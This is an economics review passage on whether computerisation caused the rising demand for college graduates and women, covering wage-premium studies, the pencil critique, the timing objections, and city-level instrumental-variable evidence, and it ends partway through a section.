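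Average pay by occupation is a poor guide to how computers affect workers' pay, because the people in the occupation change. Suppose an office has five clerks on $10 an hour and five more experienced ones on $14. If computers replace the first five and cut the others' pay to $13, the average rises from $12 to $13, although every clerk is worse off. The most useful data would follow the same people for years and record when their employers bought computers, what tasks each person did before and after, and where those who left went next. Such records could also show how many of the women who typed for a living in 1980 moved into better jobs, and how many left as machines took over the typing, while younger women took the better jobs.

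## Reasons the association may not be causal

A few data sets follow the same factories or the same people for several years. They are far from complete, but they often show that the factories already employed skilled workers before they got the machines, and that the people who got computers were already well paid. Some of the association between computers and skilled labour therefore reflects which factories and people got computers, rather than an effect of the computers.

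### Skilled factories adopted first

Doms, Dunne and Troske (1997), in *Workers, Wages, and Technology*, studied American factories that used automation such as programmable controllers, computer-aided design and numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal according to a program. Factories with more of these technologies had better-educated workers, larger shares of managers, professionals and skilled craft workers, and higher wages. But the factories that adopted more automation had more skilled workforces both before and after adoption, and did not upgrade them much more than other factories did.

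Suppose 40% of the workers in one factory and 20% in another have some college education. The first factory then buys programmable machines, the second does not, and neither changes its workforce. In a survey taken afterwards, the automated factory would have twice the share of college-educated workers, even though the machines had no effect on that share. Its engineers may have made the machines worth buying, or a good manager may have wanted both the machines and educated workers.

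A permanent gap like this does not bias the main industry regressions, because they relate computers to changes in the workforce. But the regressions will still overstate the effect of computers if factories that are steadily hiring more graduates buy computers for them.

Doms and colleagues also found that factories that invested more in computers, as opposed to automated machinery, did shift further towards non-production workers. This may be because office computers favour skilled labour and shop-floor automation does not. But it may also be because non-production workers are the ones who use computers, so a factory that expands its sales or design office will buy computers for the new staff. The finding is good evidence that the two kinds of technology are associated with different changes in the workforce, but much weaker evidence about whether the investment or the change in workforce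 came first.

Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Automation After the Assembly Line*, found a different result for computerised machine tools. They predicted each industry's exposure from the types of tools it initially used and how far each type later moved to computer control. An industry that relied on lathes would thus count as highly exposed if lathes proved easy to computerise, whatever its own hiring plans. Total employment rose in more exposed industries, and gains for college-educated workers made up for losses among less educated workers.

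Both results could be right if plants with more skilled workers grew at the expense of others, which would raise an industry's skilled share even if no plant changed its mix of workers. This can't be the whole explanation, since most of the American shift towards non-production workers took place within individual plants. The results may also differ because they measure skill differently, since production workers can become better educated without becoming non-production workers.

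### More graduates, then more tools for graduates

Causation could also run from the supply of graduates to the design of computers. In *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?* (1998), Acemoglu argued that inventors earn more from a tool when more people can use it. Growth in the number of graduates therefore makes tools for them more profitable and shifts research towards such tools. Computers may favour graduates partly because there were already many graduates who could use them.

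The size of this effect depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers. With technology fixed, the log relative wage changes by −1/σ times the change in the log relative number of graduates. In the simplest version of the model, from Acemoglu's *Directed Technical Change* (2002), the change after inventors have responded is

(σ − 2) × change in log relative number of graduates

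If σ is 1.4 and the relative number of graduates grows by 10 log points, their relative wage falls by 7.1 log points at first and by 6.0 in the long run. If σ is 2, it falls by 5 and then recovers completely. If σ is above 2, it ends up higher than before the increase.

The inventors' response raises the relative demand index by (σ − 1)² times the growth in relative numbers, which is only 0.16 times that growth when σ is 1.4. The relative supply of college equivalents in the United States grew by 3.45 log points a year after 1970, so this mechanism would add about 0.55 log points a year to demand, compared with total demand growth of 3.99. The response is larger in versions where researchers build on earlier inventions for the same group.

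The timing fits Acemoglu's argument, since the number of graduates jumped in the 1970s and their wage premium rose in the 1980s. But many other changes also preceded the rise in the premium, so the timing alone does not show that the increase in graduates caused it.

If Acemoglu is right, the industry slopes can still measure a true effect, because a bank that buys the new tools wants more graduates. But it would be wrong to treat computers as a force from outside the labour market, since a country with fewer graduates in 1975 might have had different computers in 1985.

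The same formula gives a much larger response for women. With the Mexican elasticity of 2.9 between men and women, a 10 log point increase in women relative to men would eventually raise women's relative pay by 9 log points. But the model was built for graduates, and this calculation is not evidence that anyone designed office software with women in mind.

### The pay of computer users

Economists first looked for a direct effect of computers on individual pay. In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1993, Krueger (1991) asked whether Americans who used a computer at work earned more than similar people who did not. He used Current Population Survey data on about 13,400 workers in each year.

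| Other characteristics held fixed | Pay premium, 1984 | Pay premium, 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 38.4% |
| Education, experience, sex, union membership and others | 18.5% | 20.6% |
| Same, with 8 broad occupations | 15.0% | 17.6% |
| Same, with 44 occupations instead | 11.3% | 13.9% |
| Same, with 48 industries as well | 9.0% | 11.4% |

The premium shrinks with every set of controls, so it might shrink further if the survey recorded more about each worker. But controlling for occupation may remove part of a true effect, since one reward of learning to program may be a better job.

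Krueger tested in several ways whether employers simply gave computers to their best workers. One test compared people who used a computer only at home with people who used one only at work. In 1989 the home users earned about 7 log points more than people who used no computer at all, and the work users earned 17.7 log points more. If hidden talent explained everything, the two gaps should have been about the same. The home gap still suggests that talent may explain part of the work gap, because employers have little reason to pay people more for using a computer at home, unless they used it for work. Subtracting the home gap from the work gap leaves about 11 log points.

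Another check used a survey of young people that included school grades and test scores. Among those with exactly a high school education, controlling for grades, test scores and parents' education hardly changed the computer-use wage premium of about 11 log points. However, the survey asked whether they had ever used a computer on a job, not whether they used one in the job for which their wage was recorded.

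Krueger also telephoned 141 agencies that placed temporary secretaries, and 83 answered at least some questions. On average, they estimated that a secretary with computer skills earned $12.77 an hour and an otherwise identical secretary without them earned $9.14. Comparing otherwise identical workers is an advantage, but 62% of the agencies provided computer training themselves, so they were not neutral judges of its value. The gap they reported was also several times the 9% that Krueger found among secretaries in the 1989 household survey.

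The pay premium for computer use seemed to explain about 40% of the rise in the return to education between 1984 and 1989. Without controlling for computer use, an extra year of schooling was associated with 7.6 log points more pay in 1984 and 8.6 in 1989, a rise of 1.0. With that control, the figures were 6.9 and 7.5, a rise of 0.6.

### Pencils

DiNardo and Pischke, in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (1997), applied the same method to German surveys that also asked about simpler tools. They found a wage premium for computer use much like the American one, but also large premiums for people who used calculators, telephones or pencils, or who worked sitting down.

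German workers who used pencils earned more because they had office jobs, or abilities that the survey did not record, rather than because they could use a pencil. Computer users may have earned more for the same reasons.

In *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, Spitz-Oener (2007) repeated the analysis with the next wave of the German survey. The table gives DiNardo and Pischke's estimates for the first three waves and Spitz-Oener's for the last, in log points. Except in the first row, the regressions include all the tools together, so each figure is the premium for one tool with the others held fixed.

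| Tool | 1979 | 1985–86 | 1991–92 | 1998–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, without the other tools | 11.2 | 15.7 | 17.1 | 20.4 |
| Computer | 6.6 | 10.5 | 12.6 | 14.6 |
| Calculator | 1.7 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Telephone | 7.2 | 4.3 | 4.5 | −1.9 |
| Pen or pencil | 6.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Sitting while working | 5.8 | 5.0 | – | 6.5 |

In 1979 the wage premium for using a pencil at work was almost as large as the premium for using a computer, and the premium for using a telephone was slightly larger. By 1998–99 the pencil premium had disappeared, while the computer premium had grown. Spitz-Oener suggests that this happened because the work of pencil users and computer users had diverged. In 1979 both groups had much the same jobs, as office workers, technicians and sales clerks. Twenty years later computer users still had those jobs, but pencil users were more often mechanics, electricians,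 masons or nurses.

Spitz-Oener tested this by relating changes in each occupation's tasks to changes in its use of each tool between 1979 and 1998–99. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Task | Coefficient on computer use | Coefficient on pencil use |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | 0.086 (0.032) | 0.025 (0.025) |
| Non-routine interactive | 0.188 (0.031) | −0.112 (0.023) |
| Routine cognitive | −0.312 (0.105) | 0.913 (0.130) |
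| Routine manual | −0.561 (0.148) | 0.074 (0.059) |
| Non-routine manual | 0.128 (0.085) | −0.320 (0.077) |

The most useful part of Spitz-Oener's reply is the finding that computer and pencil use were associated with different changes in work. Work shifted from routine to analytic and interactive tasks where computer use grew faster, as Autor, Levy and Murnane predicted, but towards routine cognitive tasks where pencil use grew faster.

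The disappearance of the pencil premium is less convincing as evidence that the computer premium is causal. By 1998–99, 92% of the workers surveyed used a pencil and 57% used a computer, so pencil use no longer distinguished office workers from others, but computer use still might have. The pencil premium would therefore have disappeared even if both premiums had reflected only the kind of job people had. Sitting down at work was also still associated with 6.5 log points higher pay.

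Like Krueger's, Spitz-Oener's premium shrinks with more controls. It was 18.2 log points with personal characteristics held fixed, 12.3 after adding the tasks people did, and 7.6 after adding employer characteristics and 77 occupations. It did not differ significantly between men and women, which does not support the idea that women gain more from using the same machine.

In *Computers and the Wage Structure*, Handel questioned the size of Krueger's wage premium for computer use, which was more than twice the return to a year of education. If the premium rewarded computer skill, the average user would need the equivalent of two years' schooling to learn the job's software. In a 1991 survey, 21.4% of workers who answered said their computer skills were not good enough for their job. These workers should have earned less than users with adequate skills, but Handel's regressions did not show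 this. About a fifth of the sample did not answer, so the result is suggestive at best.

Following the same people over time should separate the effect of computer use from that of talent, since a person's talent stays roughly constant when they start using a computer. Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz (1999) did this with French data in *New Technologies, Wages, and Worker Selection*. They found that computer users earned 15–20% more than other workers, but had already earned more before they got computers, and that the computers themselves added only about 2%. Spitz-Oener objects that such studies estimate the premium only from people who start or stop using a computer. If employers rarely cut anyone's pay, those who stop will keep their old wage, and the method will understate the premium. Even so, the French result makes it hard to believe that computer skill alone raises wages by 15% or more.

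### Why industry shares are a different matter

Computers can raise demand for graduates even if workers earn no premium for using them, a point that Spitz-Oener credits to the economist Kevin Lang. Many economists nevertheless thought the pencil paper had settled the argument about computers and pay.

Suppose a bank's clerks type loan applications into a system that approves the simple ones. The loan manager, a graduate who never uses a computer, now spends the whole day on difficult cases. The bank raises the manager's pay from $20 an hour to $25 and leaves the clerks' pay at $12. In a study of computer use at this bank, users would earn less than the non-user. Yet the computers raised demand for the graduate, and this would appear as a rise in graduates' share of the bank's wage bill.

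The pencil finding is a problem for the industry regressions that use the keyboard survey. If having a computer is largely a sign of having an office job, then an industry where computer use grows quickly may just be one where office work is growing quickly. The closest equivalent of the pencil test for industries is Autor and colleagues' comparison of computers with other advanced equipment, such as photocopiers. It supports the view that computers are special, so the evidence for that view is better for industries than for individuals. However, the same study's figure for the 1960s suggests that some of the slope has nothing to do with PCs.

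### The wrong decade

Card and DiNardo (2002), in *Skill-Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality*, asked whether computers could explain the changes in American pay as a whole. Their main objection to this explanation was that wage inequality rose sharply in the early 1980s and then levelled off in the 1990s, while computers kept improving and more people used them at work.

The timing of the early rise in inequality also fits poorly with an explanation based on computers. *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality* (Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz, 2013) reports that David Howell noted in 1994 that the largest increase in inequality took place between 1979 and 1982. Krueger reports that fewer than 10% of American workplaces had a personal computer in 1984, compared with over 35% in 1989. *Computers and the Wage Structure* also dates most of the growth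 in inequality since 1979 to the early 1980s and describes this as inconsistent with a primary role for computers.

The fall in the real minimum wage fits the timing of the rise in US wage inequality in the early 1980s better than computerisation does. Congress left the minimum at $3.35 an hour from January 1981 until April 1990, while inflation cut its value by nearly a third. Card and DiNardo thought that this explained much of the timing.

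Supporters of the computer explanation have two good replies. First, workers also used computers other than PCs. In October 1984, a quarter of all workers already used a computer directly, many of them presumably through terminals connected to larger machines. Second, slower growth in the supply of graduates helped start the rise in the college premium around 1980, so demand for them need not have sped up then.

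Autor, Katz and Kearney (2008) gave the other reply in *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality*, by looking separately at the upper and lower halves of the wage distribution. The gap between high and middle earners kept widening after the 1980s, while the gap between middle and low earners stopped growing. A fall in the minimum wage can hardly have raised lawyers' pay relative to clerks' for more than two decades. Computers could have done so by taking over routine work in the middle, without competing with cleaners and drivers at the bottom. Goldin and Katz also attribute the growth in demand for skills largely to technology.

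In 2013, Mishel, who had criticised the computer explanation in 1997, and two colleagues tested this newer version. If computers changed pay by reducing the number of middle-wage jobs, the decline in those jobs should line up with the changes in pay. They found that middle-wage occupations had declined fairly steadily since at least 1950, whereas the pay gap between middle and low earners rose sharply from about 1979 and began to fall around 1987. The steady decline in middle-wage jobs is therefore a poor explanation for the changes in the gap.

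They found little or no connection, decade by decade, between the growth of an occupation's share of jobs and the growth of its pay. In service occupations such as cleaning and care work, almost all of the pay growth between 1980 and 2005 came in the late 1990s, when their share of jobs was flat, and most of the job growth came in the 2000s, when their pay was falling. Rising demand for these workers should have increased their jobs and pay together. A large and growing part of the increase in inequality also took place between people in the same detailed occupation, which a theory about occupations does not explain.

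The timing objection is strong against the theory that computers explain American inequality in general. It is weaker against the claim about graduates, because the gap between middle and low earners is mostly not a gap between people with and without degrees. It applies to that claim only in the 1990s, when growth in relative demand for graduates slowed on Autor and colleagues' own index while computer use kept rising.

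### Men and women with the same schooling

Card and DiNardo also used the gender pay gap to test whether using a computer raises pay. Among workers without a degree, women were much more likely than men to use a computer, because many of the women were clerks and many of the men were manual workers. Among college graduates, men were at least as likely as women to use one. If computer use raises pay, the gap should have narrowed among workers without a degree and narrowed less, or widened, among graduates. Instead, it followed much the same path in both groups, with most of the narrowing in the 1980s.

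Computer use cannot have narrowed the gender pay gap much, even if Krueger's wage premium for it is taken at face value. Women's lead over men in computer use grew from 8 percentage points in 1984 to 11.6 in 1989. With premiums of 17.0 and 18.8 log points in those years, the lead was worth 1.4 log points of relative pay in 1984 and 2.2 in 1989. Handel is right that computers narrowed the gender gap in Krueger's results, but only by about 0.8 log points in five years. Women's annual earnings rose from about 60% to 72% of men's over the 1980s, or about 9 log points every five years, so the premium accounts for less than a tenth of the narrowing.

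This calculation does not apply to Weinberg's argument about physical strength, which does not require women to use computers more than men do. But if that argument is right, women without a degree should have gained most, since their alternatives included the most physical jobs. Women with and without degrees followed similar paths, which is also a problem for this version.

The race between supply and demand that Taniguchi and Yamada describe could explain the similar paths, but only if, by coincidence, it left the gap among graduates looking like the gap among everyone else. Card and DiNardo drew the simpler conclusion that something other than computers narrowed the gap for women at all levels of schooling.

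### Trade, unions and the minimum wage

Even without computers, imports, weaker unions and a lower minimum wage could all have raised the relative pay of graduates. Berman and colleagues estimate that trade had a small effect in American manufacturing, though the role of outsourcing is more uncertain.

Changes in unions and minimum wages probably had larger effects on pay. Handel cites DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996), who found that both contributed substantially to American wage inequality in the 1980s. How these changes affect the evidence on computers depends on where they happened.

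Union decline and the minimum wage do not easily explain why industries with more computers shifted further towards graduates. Union decline strongly affected manufacturing and transport, but it could have had little effect in banking and insurance, where few workers had been members and computers spread fastest. If weaker unions lowered the pay of workers without degrees, they raised graduates' share of the wage bill most in industries with few computers. That would flatten the slope between computers and graduates' share. The minimum wage similarly matters most in shops and restaurants, not in banks.

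A fall in the minimum wage pushes up the demand index, which changes the size of the trend to be explained. Any share of "growth in demand" attributed to computers is then calculated from the wrong total.

The decline in the minimum wage should have widened the gender pay gap in the 1980s, because more women than men earned the minimum. The decline of unions should have narrowed the gap by lowering the pay of men, who were more likely than women to be members. Neither change can explain why more women had jobs.

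### Other reasons women gained

There are more rival explanations for the association with female labour. Education is the most obvious, because it changed what women could do in the same jobs where computers were spreading. Nedelkoska and colleagues partly controlled for this by holding the growth in women's college share fixed, which reduced their coefficient on computerisation by about a sixth. This accounts for degrees, but not for women's move from studying teaching to studying business and law.

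Contraception gave young women more reason to train for a career, since they could expect to finish the training. American states gave unmarried women under 21 legal access to the pill at different times in the 1960s and 1970s. *The Opt-In Revolution?* (Bailey, Hershbein and Miller, 2012) uses these differences to estimate that the pill accounted for about 10% of the narrowing of the gender gap in the 1980s and 30% in the 1990s. The pill had this effect largely by encouraging women to stay in work and choose better-paid occupations. Workers in many of these occupations came to use computers heavily, so the pill could produce an association between computers and women's employment. The placebo test for 1940 to 1970 would not detect this effect, because most of these women started their careers after that period.

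Anti-discrimination law follows a similar pattern. Congress passed the Equal Pay Act in 1963 and banned sex discrimination in employment in 1964, but the gender pay gap hardly moved for 15 years, and many researchers thought the laws had failed. Bailey, Helgerman and Stuart (2024), in *How the 1963 Equal Pay Act and 1964 Civil Rights Act Shaped the Gender Gap in Pay*, compared states with and without earlier equal-pay laws, and jobs with large and small pay gaps. They found substantial gains in women's relative pay, mostly among women who earned less than the median. Other forces had hidden these gains in the national average. The gains came too early for computers to have caused them. The laws also gave women a route into management and the professions. If that route mattered more in offices than on building sites, it would bias the slopes for women upwards.

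Household appliances are a weaker alternative explanation for this period. In *Engines of Liberation*, Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu (2005) built a model in which cheaper washing machines, vacuum cleaners and other appliances freed married women to take jobs, and found that this could explain much of the rise in their employment over the twentieth century. But most American homes had the main appliances well before 1980. Extra time for paid work also cannot explain why women's relative pay rose after 1980.

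The growth of services, which Olivetti and Petrongolo found important for women's hours, need not bias a comparison of women's share within industries, because a hospital can hire relatively more women whether or not hospitals are growing. But it limits how much computers can explain at national level. If services explain half of the growth in women's hours and computers explain more than half of the growth in demand for women, little is left for education, law or contraception to explain, unless the explanations overlap. They may well overlap, since computers helped some services to grow.

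### Which women work

Part of the rise in women's relative pay may come from a change in which women worked. For example, suppose employers would pay four women $10, $12, $16 and $20 an hour, in a town where men average $20. At first only the two who would earn least have jobs, because the other two are married to well-paid men and don't work. Women's average pay is $11, or 55% of men's. Later all four work, and the average rises to $14.50, or 72.5%. Women's employment has doubled and the pay gap has narrowed, even though employers offer each woman the same pay as before.

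Employment and relative pay both rose in the town, which would normally indicate rising demand, but only supply had changed. This undermines the test that seemed to show rising demand.

Mulligan and Rubinstein (2008), in *Selection, Investment, and Women's Relative Wages over Time*, found that in the United States in the 1970s, women who worked full-time all year had lower earning power, on average, than similar women who did not. By the 1990s, those who did had higher earning power. Most of the apparent narrowing of the gender wage gap came from this change in which women worked full-time.

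Researchers can't observe the wage that a woman without a paid job would have earned, so Mulligan and Rubinstein had to estimate it. One method models the decision to work, and treats marriage and young children as factors that affect whether a woman works but not what an employer would offer her. Another looks only at groups in which nearly all women work, so few wages are missing. They also checked their results against husbands' wages and IQ scores, and found the same change in the kind of women who worked.

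The assumption about children is doubtful, because a woman with young children may have lost work experience and employers may treat her differently. Other methods give different results. Blau, Kahn and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Selection into the Labor Force on the Gender Wage Gap*, used a survey that follows the same families over time and found that the gap narrowed even more between 1981 and 2015 after they allowed for who was working. This is evidence that women's gains in pay were real, but the size of those gains is less certain than it appears from the official series.

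Mulligan and Rubinstein linked the change to the skill premium. When pay rises most for skilled work, the incentive to take a job grows most for skilled women. If computers raised the skill premium, they could therefore have brought more women into work without raising demand for women's labour relative to men's.

Cerina, Moro and Rendall (2021), in *The Role of Gender in Employment Polarization*, model the growth of American women's employment in both well-paid and badly paid jobs between 1980 and 2008. In their model, technology raises the pay of skilled workers, and skilled women respond by doing less housework and more paid work. They then buy some of the cooking, cleaning and childcare they used to do themselves, which creates badly paid jobs, many of them for women.

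For example, a woman trained as an accountant might stay at home while the job pays $20 an hour and childcare costs $12. If the pay rises to $30, she might go back to work and hire another woman as a childminder. Two more women would then have jobs, even if neither is better than men at using a computer.

The model reproduces the American pattern well, including its absence before 1980. But it assumes skill-biased technological change and does not measure computers, so it shows how a rise in demand for skill could spread to women, but does not show what caused the rise. The two claims are also less independent than they look, because anything that weakens the case that computers raised demand for graduates also weakens the case that they raised women's employment by this route. The route works only while the skill premium is rising, so it can hardly have added much after 2000.

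### Which claim each objection affects

The table separates objections about the slope between computers and relative demand from objections about how much of the national trend computers can explain. Studies of cities and of broadband networks can address some of the biases in the slope, but not most of the problems of national timing.

| Threat | Direction of bias | Claim it hurts more |
|---|---|---|
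| Skilled workplaces adopt computers first | Slope too steep | Graduates |
| More graduates lead inventors to make tools for them | Little in the slope; overstates computers as an independent cause | Graduates |
| Employers give computers to their best workers | Individual pay premium too high; less effect on industry shares | Graduates |
| Demand slowed in the 1990s while computers spread | Share of the trend credited to computers too high | Graduates |
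| The gender gap narrowed alike at all levels of schooling | Share of the trend credited to computers too high | Women |
| Imports and outsourcing | Slope somewhat too steep | Graduates |
| Weaker unions and a lower minimum wage | Slope possibly too flat; growth in demand overstated | Graduates |
| Women's education, contraception and anti-discrimination law | Slope too steep | Women |
| Growth of services | Little in the slope within industries; share of the trend too high | Women |
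| More women with high earning power in work | Women's pay gains and wage-bill share overstate demand | Women |
| A higher skill premium draws skilled women into work | Direct effect of computers on demand for women too high | Women |

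## Evidence from instruments, natural experiments and economy-wide models

To rule out reverse causation, economists need differences in computer use that employers' hiring did not cause. They have looked for places that got more computers because of factors fixed beforehand, such as a town's old industries, its nineteenth-century schools or its place in the broadband rollout.

### Building a shift-share instrument

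A shift-share instrument predicts how many computers a place will get by combining its initial mix of industries with each industry's national growth in computers. *Robots, computers, and the gender wage gap* (Ge and Zhou, 2020) reports that US computing equipment grew by about $4,610 per worker in finance and insurance between 1990 and 2015, and by $280 in construction. The table applies these figures to two imaginary towns with no other industries.

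| Town | Workers in finance, 1990 | Workers in construction, 1990 | Predicted growth in computing equipment per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | 0.3 × $4,610 + 0.7 × $280 = $1,579 |
| B | 10% | 90% | 0.1 × $4,610 + 0.9 × $280 = $713 |

Each town's predicted equipment per worker is based only on its 1990 industry mix and national figures, so it does not change if a bank in town A hires graduates in 1998 and buys computers for them. Suppose the college wage premium then rises by 2 points more in A than in town B. Predicted equipment is $866 per worker higher in A, so the implied effect is about 2.3 points for each extra $1,000 per worker.

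The prediction has to track the computers that places actually bought, which is easy to check. It is much harder to show that finance towns had no other reason to see the premium rise faster. Researchers can argue either that the 1990 industry mix was unrelated to other changes in local pay, or that the industries that computerised fastest were not also the ones that went through other upheavals, such as deregulation. The second argument requires many industries, so that coincidences average out. With only two, the effect of computers cannot be separated from the effect of anything else that happened to finance after 1990.

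The national figures should also not depend much on any one place. New York's banks make up a large part of American finance, so their hiring and buying could affect the prediction for New York. Researchers can avoid this by using the industry's growth in the rest of the country or in other countries.

A placebo test on earlier decades often reveals a bad instrument. But finding no earlier trend is reassuring only if the estimate is precise enough to detect one.

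### Personal computers went where graduates were cheap

*Should the PC be Considered a Technological Revolution?* (Beaudry, Doms and Lewis, 2010) compares American cities whose workers had different levels of education before the PC arrived. In its model, firms can keep an old way of working or switch to a new one that uses PCs and needs more graduates. Switching is most profitable where graduates are plentiful and therefore cheaper to hire.

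For example, suppose one city has 20 graduates for every 100 other workers, and graduates earn 2.0 times as much as the others. A second city has 40 per 100, and its graduates earn only 1.4 times as much. When PCs arrive, more firms switch to them in the second city, which raises its graduates' pay. Firms keep switching until neither method is cheaper, which happens at the same pay ratio in both cities, say 2.1. The second city ends up with more PCs and a much larger rise in the graduate pay premium, but its premium is no higher than the first city's.

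The last prediction is useful because a simpler theory, in which some cities just happen to get more PCs, predicts a higher premium there.

Beaudry and colleagues tested the model on 217 metropolitan areas, using a marketing company's surveys of about 160,000 workplaces. They adjusted the number of PCs per worker for each workplace's size and detailed industry, so a city does not count as a heavy user just because it has many banks. The median city had one PC for every six workers in 1990 and one for every two in 2000.

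People may have moved to cities where they expected skilled work to grow, so Beaudry and colleagues also used an instrument from a century earlier, the share of 15- to 19-year-olds enrolled in school in 1880. The highest rates were in small midwestern and western cities, and many of the lowest were near the Mexican border. In cities where the 1880 enrolment rate was 10 percentage points higher, the ratio of college equivalents to other workers was about 4.5% higher in 1980.

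The table shows what was associated with a 10% higher ratio of college equivalents to other workers in 1980. Changes in the premium are in log points, and standard errors are in brackets. The last two rows cover 151 cities and use a slightly different measure of the premium, which Beaudry and colleagues could also calculate for the earlier period.

| Outcome | Simple regression with controls | Instrument: 1880 school enrolment |
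|---|---|---|
| PCs per 100 workers, 2000 | 1.1 (0.2) | 1.8 (0.8) |
| Change in college premium, 1980–2000 | 1.1 (0.3) | 2.1 (0.8) |
| Same, alternative measure | 0.9 (0.3) | 1.6 (1.0) |
| Change in college premium, 1940s to 1980 | −0.4 (0.6) | −1.2 (2.9) |

More educated cities adopted more PCs, and their college premium rose faster after 1980 but not before. The simple regression for the earlier period is moderately convincing, because the estimate plus two standard errors is 0.8, just below the PC-era estimate of 0.9. The instrumented version is too imprecise to be a useful check.

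The college premium also fits the model. Cities where the premium was 10 log points lower in 1980 had about two more PCs per 100 workers in 2000, or five more when Beaudry and colleagues used the 1880 instrument. By 2000 the level of the premium was unrelated to the number of PCs, with a slope of almost exactly zero. Yet among individuals in many of the same cities in 2001, the college premium was 15 points larger for computer users than for non-users. This discrepancy is another reason to distrust comparisons between individual computer users and non-users.

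College workers made up 16% of the workforce in Hickory, North Carolina, in 1980 and 44% in Tallahassee, Florida. The estimates imply that the premium rose by about 14 log points more in a city like Tallahassee than in one like Hickory, which is roughly as much as it rose in the average city.

This is good evidence that having an educated workforce led to computer adoption, so part of the slope between computers and graduates in the industry regressions probably reflects reverse causation. But graduates' relative pay also rose in these cities, so demand for them must have grown as well.

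The design cannot separate the effect of PCs from that of anything else that brought higher returns in educated cities after 1980. The 1880 instrument predicts a city's schooling, and schooling may have brought in research, consulting or better managers along with the computers. Beaudry and colleagues concede that no historical instrument can rule this out. They checked one rival explanation, that cheaper trade between cities had moved skill-intensive industries to places with many graduates, and found that those industries had hardly moved. A city's initial lead in college workers was associated with a change in industry mix only 2% as large, with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

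The results also complicate the standard account of supply and demand. In 1980, cities with relatively more college workers had a lower premium, but the shallow slope implied an elasticity of substitution between 6 and 16, far above the 1.4 usual for the whole country. By 2000 the slope had disappeared. In the model, the slope disappears while firms are switching, because extra graduates lead more firms to switch instead of lowering graduates' pay. If the same is true nationally, sending more people to college would have done little to hold down the premium in those years, whereas Katz and Murphy's approach implies the opposite.

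### One skill price and two pay gaps

From 1980 to 2000 the American college premium rose while the gender wage gap narrowed. In *Do Male-Female Wage Differentials Reflect Differences in the Return to Skill?*, Beaudry and Lewis (2012; journal version 2014) asked whether a single change could explain both. They assume that all workers supply some physical labour and some cognitive and interpersonal skill, that graduates have more of this skill than other workers, and that women have more of it relative to physical labour than men.

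Suppose every man supplies 10 units of physical labour and every woman 7, while a graduate of either sex supplies 8 units of cognitive skill and a non-graduate 4. Physical labour pays $1 a unit and cognitive skill $1.50. Without a degree, a man earns $16 and a woman $13, or 81% as much. A male graduate earns $22, which is 38% more than a man without a degree. If computers then double the price of cognitive skill to $3 and everyone's abilities stay the same, women without a degree earn 86% as much as men without one, and the male graduate's premium rises to 55%.

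Beaudry and Lewis used the same kind of PC data to compare 230 metropolitan areas, with each city's skill mix in 1980 as the instrument for PCs. The next table shows the effect of 10 more PCs per 100 workers on changes in the two gaps between 1980 and 2000, in log points. The gender gap compares men and women with similar schooling.

| Regression | Gender wage gap | College wage premium |
|---|---|---|
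| No instrument, few controls | −2.0 (0.5) | +3.1 (0.9) |
| No instrument, all controls | −0.9 (0.7) | +2.0 (0.6) |
| Instrument, few controls | −2.4 (0.6) | +4.6 (1.4) |
| Instrument, all controls | −4.4 (1.6) | +5.7 (1.8) |

All the estimates have the predicted sign, but the result for women is less robust than the result for graduates. Without the instrument, the result for women shrinks by more than half and loses statistical significance when Beaudry and Lewis add controls for industry mix, state, demography and women's employment. The result for graduates holds with the same controls.

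Scaling these slopes up to the whole country gives implausible totals. The average city went from practically no PCs in 1980 to about 50 per 100 workers in 2000. Multiplying that increase by the instrumental-variable estimates predicts that the gender gap would narrow by 12 to 24 log points and the premium would rise by 23 to 28. The gap actually narrowed by 12 and the premium rose by 19. As with the industry slopes, differences between cities are not a reliable guide to the national change.

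Beaudry and Lewis used a different calculation for the national trend, based on how far the gender gap narrows when the college premium rises by 1 point for reasons linked to the 1980 skill mix. They estimated that it narrows by 0.5 to 0.8 points. At that rate, the national rise of 19.2 points in the premium would narrow the gender gap by 10 to 16 points, essentially all of the decline. Without the 1980 skill mix as an instrument, the same calculation explains about a quarter of the decline.

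However, "essentially all" refers to the price of skill, which computers are not alone in raising. Slower growth in the number of graduates also raises it, and Autor and colleagues thought this mattered a great deal after 1980. If both studies are right, computers explain less than the whole decline.

The price of skill also explains less of the decline in the gender wage gap when the same generations of women are followed over time. Part of the national decline came from younger women replacing older ones who had spent fewer years in work. Among people born between 1935 and 1964, the estimates imply that the price of skill explains about 40% to 80% of the decline, depending on the controls.

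Mulligan and Rubinstein object that the mix of women working full-time changed. Beaudry and Lewis examined this objection in 159 larger cities, using similar methods to correct women's pay for who was in work. The average narrowing of the gender pay gap vanished, as Mulligan and Rubinstein had found, but the gap still narrowed more in cities where the premium rose more. This supports the link between the premium and the gender gap, but leaves much less of a national decline for that link to explain. When Beaudry and Lewis let the correction differ from city to city, the estimate became so imprecise that zero was well within its margin of error.

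The timing is a harder problem for the PC explanation. Among 137 large cities, the gender gap narrowed by about 2.9 log points more in the 1980s in a city whose skill mix was one standard deviation higher. In the 1970s the difference was only 0.8 and not statistically significant, as Beaudry and Lewis hoped. But over the whole period from 1980 to 2000 it was about 2.3, so the 1990s, when most of the PCs arrived, seem to have added nothing. The comparison is rough because the pay measures for the two periods differ slightly. Still, if PCs narrowed the gap, the effect should have been larger in the 1990s than in the 1980s. Card and DiNardo raised much the same objection to the computer explanation of wage inequality.

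### The opposite sign for women

Ge and Zhou found that computers widened the gender wage gap. They compared 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2015, measuring computers and industrial robots separately. The figures below are the effects on the gap and on hourly pay, in log points, estimated with the full set of controls.

| Change | Gender wage gap | Men's pay | Women's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
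| $1,000 more computing equipment per worker | +4.1 (2.0) | −5.1 (4.1) | −10.9 (3.6) |
| One more robot per 1,000 workers | −0.3 (0.1) | −1.0 (0.2) | −0.6 (0.1) |

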